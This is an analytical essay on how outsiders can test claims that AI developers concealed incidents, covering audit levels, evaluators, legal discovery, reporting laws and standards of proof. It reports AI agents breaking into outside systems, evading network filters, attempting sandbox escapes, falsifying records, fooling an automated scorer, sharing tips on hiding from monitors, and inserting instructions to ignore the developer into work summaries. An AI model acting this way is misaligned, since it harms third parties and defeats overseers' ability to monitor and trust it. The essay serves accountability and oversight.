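*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, which carries out such assessments. The costs in the table are rough estimates that the paper describes as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Cost | What it can miss |
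|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, decision or employee, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties |
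| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Auditors at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes, sloppy work and gaps between policy and practice, but they are less likely to find deliberate deception. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. So a clean report at either level is weak evidence against an accusation of concealment.

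The Hugging Face inquiry is hard to place in this scheme because it examined one incident, not a company's practices. The investigators saw unredacted reasoning and interviewed staff, which resembles AAL-2. But they spent only six days on site, could not run the main model, and relied on OpenAI to tell them which records existed. As a check on whether OpenAI was hiding something, their work is closer to AAL-1.

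At AAL-3, auditors may examine any area of concern, which matters more than sample size when an accusation is specific. Suppose Larkspur has 4,000 tickets, one of which concerns the university's archive. An auditor who reads 50 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who may open any ticket can search for "archive" and then ask for the messages of whoever closed the ticket. The university needs those messages because they could show that someone at Larkspur knew and chose not to tell.

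In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought companies could adopt AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They expected AAL-3 to be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at best, and only if significant investment began soon. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay for AAL-3 audits. METR and Redwood took no fee, but an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a conflict of interest similar to that of an auditor the company pays.

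### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who already works inside a company does not have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Two weeks later, Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. A commissioned study is outside scrutiny, but it need not involve anyone working inside the company, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept its promise. Outsiders should consider either promise kept only when they can find out who the evaluators are and what their contracts allow.

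Embedded evaluators could provide evidence that the Hugging Face inquiry did not. An evaluator at Larkspur in March might have seen the alert about the archive on the day an engineer read it. That would show when the company knew, without relying on its own account. But if Larkspur could veto what the evaluator published, the university would still have heard nothing by June. The evaluator would also depend on the company's goodwill every day, rather than for six days in a summer.

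The right to publish may therefore be more important than a permanent desk at the company. A useful contract would let evaluators report that they had found a serious incident, even if the company could remove the technical details, much as the redaction statement did for METR and Redwood. It would also let them say publicly that the company had refused them access.

### OpenAI's reports on its own models

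Outsiders will never investigate most incidents, so the public depends on companies to report them. Some of the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September reflect badly on it. In one, an unreleased model inserted instructions to ignore its developer into 27 summaries of its own work, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. One of these instructions included the statement that the agent did "not answer to corporations or governments", according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. In another case, from April, agents told to use only local files put a workbook on a public website to share it.

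Readers have little reason to doubt that these events happened, but the choice of these six is harder to interpret. According to Global News, OpenAI warned that they do not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its new framework covers. A reader who took them as typical could overestimate or underestimate how serious such incidents usually are.

OpenAI's deadlines of 6 and 12 business days do not apply to complex cases, which often involve third parties. In these cases, someone outside the company may have been harmed without knowing it.

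OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed some files that were not public. The company took 84 days to notify the agency responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. If the 84 days are counted from the breach, OpenAI may not have known about it for part of that time. Australia's prime minister then made the breach public. OpenAI could shorten this delay by setting a separate deadline for telling victims, which would not require it to publish anything.

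Disclosure was much quicker after an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training evaded network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware gives details that had become public within about a week. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before engineers stopped it. If these times are accurate, they show to the minute when the company learned of the incident. They come from OpenAI, but an investigator with access to the alert log could check them quickly.

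The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. Objective criteria would let an outsider say that the company should have published a particular case.

### Tens of thousands of cases

The six reports and the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation, which Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September, are counts of different things. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) repeats several of the original article's caveats. The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the incidents come from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave.

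Companies run so many tests that even a low rate of incidents can also produce a large total. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test it could not complete any other way. At that rate, two million such runs would produce 30,000 attempts. By contrast, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for real break-ins in July, it found three, about one for every 47,000 runs. Anyone who quotes a number of incidents should therefore explain what they counted as an incident.

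One published report can also cover many events, as the report on the 27 summaries did, so dividing six by 30,000 does not give the share of incidents that OpenAI discloses. The number of serious cases among the unpublished ones would be more useful, and an outsider with access to the full list could estimate it by sampling.

Such a sample would have to be large. Suppose the list contains 30,000 cases and an evaluator reads 100 at random without finding a serious one. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of the cases are serious, but that could still mean almost 900 cases. If only ten cases were serious, the evaluator would have to read about 7,800 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would be quicker to read every case in which an agent reached a computer outside the company, provided that someone independent had first checked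 how the company sorted the cases.

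## Records obtained by legal force

Courts, regulators and legislatures can demand records without a developer's consent, while an outside evaluator can work at a developer only for as long as the developer allows it. These public bodies can also often punish people who refuse or lie, so a developer's answers to them are usually better evidence than its press statements.

### How compulsion works

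Suppose the university sues Larkspur in an American federal court. Before the trial, each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests, a process called discovery. The university can ask for Larkspur's logs, send written questions that the company must answer under oath, and have its own lawyers question employees under oath in depositions. It can also send a subpoena, a legally binding demand, to an outsider such as the cloud provider. If Larkspur disobeys an order to produce the logs, the judge can fine it or treat the disputed point as proved.

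The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony without first suing. A company that receives a demand can petition to narrow or cancel it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Compulsory demands for records can cover informal conversations as well as official files. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) describes orders that the FTC sent to nine companies in October for an unrelated study. The orders covered chats, text messages, employees' own devices and material in AI tools such as ChatGPT, and gave the companies 45 days to answer. If managers decide not to disclose something, they may mention that decision in a chat even if they would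 never record it in the minutes.

An oath also makes a denial more informative. Suppose Larkspur's press office would deny destroying the archive 95 per cent of the time if the company was responsible, and 99 per cent of the time if it was not. Its denial lowers the university's estimate only from 57 to 56 per cent. Now suppose Larkspur's head of infrastructure has to answer under oath, knowing the university's lawyers will see the logs. If she would deny it 40 per cent of the time if Larkspur was responsible and 95 per cent of the time if it was not, her denial lowers the estimate from 57 to 36 per cent. But the threat of a perjury charge only deters lies that somebody could expose. "I don't recall" is hard to disprove, so a witness can say it at little risk.

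Discovery covers only material relevant to the lawsuit. The university could get messages about its archive but probably not the results of an unrelated safety test.

Another limit is privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this can include what employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who read the alert on 10 March therefore can't refuse to say so just because she also told a lawyer. But a lawyer's advice on whether to inform the university would normally stay secret, and it might be the best evidence of why Larkspur chose not to. Privilege therefore tends to block proof of a company's motives more than proof of what its systems did.

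Even if the university obtains the evidence, the public may not see it. Judges often issue protective orders that let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and they can seal documents that the parties file. If the case settles before trial, the university might know who closed the ticket but be forbidden to tell anyone. The FTC must also generally keep confidential what it obtains by compulsion, so the public can infer little about what it has found from its silence during an investigation.

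### Inferences from destroyed evidence

A court cannot make a company produce a log that no longer exists, but it may draw an adverse inference from the log's absence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it. The boy refused to sell, and the shop returned the setting without the stones. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. This assumption settled only the stones' value, since other evidence showed that the shop had taken them.

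In *Blatch v Archer* (1774), Lord Mansfield stated the broader principle that one should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce or contradict. On this principle, the university's incomplete evidence deserves more weight if Larkspur could easily refute it and doesn't try.

American federal courts are more cautious about electronic records, because companies routinely delete them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies only under these conditions:

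- The party should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
- It lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Nobody can restore or replace the information through further discovery.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order whatever is necessary to repair the harm, such as allowing evidence about the loss at trial. For the most severe sanctions, the judge must first find that the party that lost the information intended to keep the other side from using it in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the party.

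The committee that drafted the rule rejected earlier decisions that allowed such a presumption for mere negligence. It reasoned that careless people lose records that would have helped them as well as ones that would have hurt them. If Larkspur's software erases every log after 90 days, the March logs will disappear whether or not they contain the command that overwrote the archive, so their absence is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

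But suppose somebody deletes the logs by hand two days after the university's lawyers write to the company. If 10 per cent of guilty companies and 1 per cent of innocent ones would do this, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the university's estimate rises from 57 to 93 per cent. The 1 per cent has to include companies that were hiding something else in the same logs, such as a different accident. Rule 37(e) binds only judges, so readers may raise their estimate after a suspicious deletion even if nobody has proved intent.

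### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York want to know why it deleted two collections of books, Books1 and Books2. They say the books came from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. OpenAI deleted the collections in 2022, before it launched ChatGPT and before the first authors sued in 2023.

OpenAI first said it had deleted the collections because it was no longer using them. It later withdrew this explanation and claimed that all its reasons were privileged. On 24 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason and then call it privileged to avoid discovery. She ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion and to let the authors' lawyers question its in-house lawyers. Many of the messages came from a Slack channel once called "excise-libgen" and later "project-clear".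 She found that most of the channel's messages neither asked for nor gave legal advice.

OpenAI said it disagreed and would appeal to the district judge, Sidney Stein. A later ruling may have changed the order, so anyone who relies on it should check how that appeal ended. The order concerned only access to the messages and contained no finding that OpenAI had destroyed evidence in bad faith.

To obtain the most severe sanctions under Rule 37(e), the authors would first have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen in 2022 that it would be sued. If OpenAI argued that some of the messages were protected because lawyers had prepared them for an expected lawsuit, it would help the authors prove that it expected one. A general claim of privilege would not have this effect, because ordinary legal advice is privileged even if nobody expects a lawsuit.

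The authors would also have to prove why the company deleted the books. The channel's original name suggests that staff deleted them because of where they came from, not just because nobody was using them. But a company might delete pirated books because it no longer wants to possess them, or to keep authors from finding out that it ever did. Lawyers would probably be involved either way. A message about hiding the books from future plaintiffs would be evidence of concealment, while a preserved list of the deleted titles would be evidence against it.

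The messages could also affect damages. US copyright law normally allows up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Messages in which staff worried about the legality of the books would help the authors prove wilfulness even if the deletion broke no rule.

### What Musk v. OpenAI put on record

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable mission and enriching themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the three-week trial in Oakland, California, produced hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and text messages.

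On 18 May 2026, the jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the verdict was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders were honest with Musk.

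Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune, the judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss on the spot. Engadget, which quotes less of her remark, reports that she threatened to dismiss an appeal "on the spot", but a trial judge cannot do that.

The testimony about Altman is still useful. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness, and former chief technology officer Mira Murati said he told different people opposite things. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." He admitted that people had made the accusations but not that they were true.

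These witnesses support the board's original explanation for removing Altman in 2023, that he had not been candid with it. But they are less independent of one another than they seem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. In a deposition for the same case, made public in November 2025, a lawyer questioned him under oath and he said that most of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. A reader could not have learned this from the memo alone. Part of what the directors believed may therefore have come from her, though Toner also described things she had experienced herself.

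The trial revealed much more about money and control than about safety. WCBI's *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, an Associated Press report, quotes a 2018 email in which Musk told the other founders that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Judge Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. The fact that no concealed safety test appears in the trial record is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI had none.

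### When each employee knows only part

Internal records often show that several employees each knew part of what happened, without showing that any one of them knew all of it. Suppose one Larkspur engineer knows that an agent overwrote files on an outside server. A second knows that the server's address belongs to the university, and a receptionist has taken a call about a missing archive. None of them knows that the agent destroyed the university's archive.

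Courts generally attribute to a company whatever an employee learns while doing her job, but that rule does not settle whether courts may combine what several employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court approved an instruction that let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid liability by dividing information among their employees.

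Another appeals court was more sceptical in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), which concerned false claims for government money. It objected that adding up what innocent employees knew could make a company guilty of knowingly submitting a false claim even if nobody there knew the claim was false. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council in London held that the purpose of the law in question determines whose knowledge counts as the company's.

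Combined knowledge might establish that Larkspur knew about the incident, and perhaps that it had a duty to report it. But it cannot establish that Larkspur chose not to tell the university, because at least one person must have understood enough to make that choice. So a court could correctly find that a company knew about an incident even though nobody there concealed it.

The law can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that someone is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. A developer whose managers expected its agents' transcripts to show break-ins, and who ordered staff not to read them, could therefore count as knowing about the break-ins. A developer would not count as knowing merely because it had not got round to reading its transcripts.

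### Duties to report incidents

Lawsuits and investigations usually begin only after somebody becomes suspicious. Reporting laws are meant to inform officials before anyone suspects a problem, but they cover fewer incidents than their names suggest.

| Rule | What counts | Who is told | How fast | Whether the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No duty to publish |
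| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The same authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incidents defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report by the office |

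Nolan says Article 55 sets deadlines of 15 days and two days, but the article doesn't specify a number of days. The deadlines for these models are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A company that has not signed must still report, but it can more easily dispute which delays are "undue".

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the following:

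- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the code, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a report made long after an incident may be lawful if the company discovered the incident late.

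The messages on the German wiki caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. They were a nuisance to its operator, but hardly serious harm to property. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about them, but that does not prove it had a duty to, since it may have done so as a precaution.

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident if it is one of these:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
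2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using models internally, as Charnock and colleagues note. The European code requires developers to describe internal use in their model reports, including whether they use a model to develop or evaluate other models.

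The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than the final one. It covered a model acting on its own, and not at a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's definition closely but gives developers much less time to report.

Tyler Johnston is probably right that US transparency laws would not cover the wiki incident. New York's law was not in force. Nobody was hurt and nobody stole a model's weights, so only California's fourth category could apply. According to Nolan, the agents shared tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors, which could count as deceiving their developer. They were apparently answering research questions, so the exception for tests that provoke deception would not apply. But the law also requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe,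 such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and trading answers on an abandoned website is weak evidence of that.

The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, because some agents falsified their own records and broke into another company's systems. A cautious lawyer might advise reporting it, but another might argue that the agents were only trying to fool an automated scorer. The developer first decides whether to report the incident, and officials can't correct that decision if they never hear of it.

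A federal task force has since ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Axios. The task force's definition of a safety incident determines whether the order would have covered the wiki, and its legal powers determine whether a company could safely ignore the order.

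### The Medicare breach in Australia

The breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics shows how long a developer can take to report an incident that these laws would probably not cover. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. The government tabled these records in parliament on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

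On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the breach. It was apparently unaware of the breach for at most 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29. Tom's Hardware's figure of 84 days probably combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. The date in August still comes from OpenAI, and a search of its internal tickets could confirm it.

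The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. A company hoping to attract little attention might choose such an address, but so might an engineer following the normal reporting procedure, which makes the choice very weak evidence of concealment. In the email, OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions and gave supporting evidence. It said it had found no sign that the model had accessed personal information or patients' records.

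Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. By then the government was also keeping the breach from the public, and could give a reason developers often give, that it was still establishing the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September.

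AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary inquiry then called the chief executives of both companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined, and in practice an Australian committee has little power to compel a witness who stays in the United States. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

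Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. He was admitting that OpenAI withheld information, but the reason he gave was not concealment. His explanation is plausible for part of the delay, since the technical detail in the email must have taken time to establish, but a short warning in August would have needed far less work.

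OpenAI sent the email only days after it publicly confirmed the wiki incident, when it had reason to expect more scrutiny. That timing could suggest concealment, but OpenAI had been reviewing old transcripts since the Hugging Face attack, so it might have sent the email that week anyway. Internal messages between 12 August and 10 September would show whether staff were still investigating or waiting for permission to write.

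Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If he is right, Services Australia's silence over the summer was not evidence that its portal was secure. He told the committee that OpenAI knew of no further cybersecurity events involving Australian websites. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

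Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. The value of this assurance depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and is examining tests dating back to November 2025. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a requirement.

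### American inquiries

Congress has mostly sent OpenAI letters so far, which a company can answer selectively. House members asked OpenAI to provide logs of the Hugging Face incident by 24 August. OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not provided the requested logs at all. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI sent extracts, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing what it sent.

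Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter dated 9 September. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October. In one, he asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. A full answer would help outsiders begin to estimate how often such incidents happen.

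Hawley also alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. He cited METR's investigation, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR did not determine when OpenAI learned of the misbehavior. To prove the allegation, he would need OpenAI's alerts and internal messages from July. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the senators' inquiries by referring to the detailed report the company had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main visible product of Hawley's investigation so far is his letter.

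On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of at least 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, lists security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies among the subjects. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. If a company advertised its safeguards as reliable while its own records showed repeated failures, concealing those failures could support a charge of deception. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a concealed failure that didn't contradict anything the company had told consumers.

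On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. The demands are for testimony to the FTC itself, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress. Infobae reports that as of 4 November the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

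Infobae also lists METR among the organisations under investigation. METR's researchers have seen a fuller version of their report on the Hugging Face attack than the public has, so the FTC could ask them for passages that OpenAI removed. But the FTC would not be free to publish everything it received.

Weeks before the FTC demanded documents from the two companies, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. His statement fits poorly with METR's finding that hundreds of agents had joined an attack nobody had asked for, unless he meant that they were pursuing an assigned goal by unauthorised means. His office does not make the statement more reliable than a company's press release, because outsiders cannot check either against the logs.

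When Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to subpoena OpenAI, which members of the minority generally cannot do. Senator Richard Blumenthal is due to lead the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In September, he asked OpenAI when it had learned about the wiki. In November, he warned companies in several unrelated inquiries that they could face subpoenas if they did not hand over documents voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*.

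Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Homeland Security Committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The plan follows a government test in which four AI systems produced plans for terrorist attacks, so the hearing may focus on misuse by customers rather than incidents inside the companies. Other investigations will also take up lawmakers' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running record of what lawmakers plan to investigate, and most of its entries from late November concern the chip maker Nvidia.

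## How much proof each decision needs

A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before someone may act on it in a given way, and it should rise with the harm a mistake would do. Senator Hawley could reasonably open an investigation into OpenAI on weak evidence, because a mistake would mainly waste some people's time. A newspaper should have stronger evidence before it calls an OpenAI manager a liar, since a false accusation could end that person's career.

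### What the legal standards permit

Courts use different standards of proof for different kinds of decision. In *Burdens of Proof* (1982), the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff asked American federal judges to put a percentage on each standard. The table gives their approximate averages.

| Standard | An example of what it permits | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Police may briefly stop and question someone | About 30% |
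| Balance of probabilities | A court may order one side of a lawsuit to pay the other | About 55% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A court may commit someone to a psychiatric hospital | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A court may convict someone of a crime | About 90% |

Individual judges gave very different answers, and courts generally refuse to put numbers on standards of proof. The exception is the balance of probabilities, which means the claim is more likely true than not.

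Reasonable suspicion must rest on specific facts. The intruder's notes file in the Larkspur example would count, but general distrust of AI companies would not. Investigating agencies often need even less than reasonable suspicion. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that the FTC may demand records just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore very weak evidence that either company broke the law.

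People often say that a serious accusation needs more proof. They may mean that serious wrongdoing is rare, which affects the base rate, or that a mistake would do great harm, which affects the standard of proof. The House of Lords separated the two in *In re B* (2008), a child protection case. It held that the standard is the balance of probabilities however grave the allegation, although judges may consider how unlikely such an event is in the circumstances. An outsider who has already set low prior odds because coordinated concealment is rare should not also raise the standard for that reason.

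### Deriving the threshold

John Kaplan, an American law professor, showed in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968) how to calculate a standard of proof from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let A be the harm from acting if the claim is false, and B the harm from not acting if it is true, each measured against the outcome of the right decision.

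- Someone who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A.
- Someone who does not act is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pB.

Acting is better when (1 − p)A < pB. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + B), and therefore:

act when p > A / (A + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the balance of probabilities. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, close to the judges' average for criminal cases.

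Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to open an inquiry into the claim that four people at Larkspur agreed to hide the loss of the archive. If the claim is false, the inquiry wastes a few weeks of work, which counts as a harm of 1. If the claim is true and the regulator doesn't investigate, the same people may hide the next accident, which counts as a harm of 19. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 per cent.

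The university puts the chance that Larkspur's agent overwrote the archive at 57 per cent. Suppose it also estimates a 70 per cent chance that somebody at Larkspur then found out, a 50 per cent chance that those who knew chose not to tell, and a 40 per cent chance that they did so by agreement. Multiplying the four figures gives about 8 per cent for the whole accusation. The accusation is probably false, but the regulator should still open the inquiry.

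Publicly accusing the four by name requires strong proof. If they are innocent, they may lose their jobs and friends, and few people read corrections, so the harm is 9. Keeping quiet for now when they are guilty does a harm of only 1, because the university can still accuse them later. The threshold is therefore 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 per cent, and the university's confidence in their guilt is far below that.

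Waiting does more harm if the agent is still loose, but the university can warn other archives without accusing anybody of a cover-up. If failing to give a needed warning does three times as much harm as giving a false one, the threshold for warning is 25 per cent. The warning depends only on whether the agent did it, and the 57 per cent probability that it did is above that threshold. An accuser who doesn't have enough proof for one action can often find a smaller action that needs less proof and achieves most of the same benefit.

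The values assigned to these harms are guesses, and people will disagree about them, but writing them down at least lets critics dispute them. If the harm of a false accusation is anywhere between 5 and 15, with B still at 1, the threshold lies between 83 and 94 per cent.

If an inquiry opens whenever a claim has at least a 5 per cent chance of being true, it will often find nothing. If every claim were just above that threshold, about 19 in 20 would turn out to be false. News that an inquiry has opened should therefore barely change anyone's opinion. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* quotes the European Commission's spokesperson as saying only that the Commission was "monitoring the situation closely" and was in contact with OpenAI, although the headline suggests that formal proceedings over the German wiki had begun.

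An investigator can also announce a verdict too early. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Hawley's letter called it "reckless" of OpenAI to go on testing after it had detected rogue behaviour. He had good reason to ask when OpenAI detected it, but by calling the testing reckless he assumed an answer in the same letter as his 16 questions.

### Why a probability is not enough

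The university's estimate of 57 per cent depends on its assumed base rate of 10 in 100. If the true figure were 30 in 100, the same evidence would give about 84 per cent. A second university might also arrive at 57 per cent after months of examining the logs and hearing from several witnesses, but a single new document could overturn the first university's estimate much more easily than the second's.

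American intelligence agencies have a rule for keeping these two things apart. Intelligence Community Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence can depend on the logic, on the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analyst understands the subject. For likelihood, analysts must choose from a fixed set of terms:

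| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

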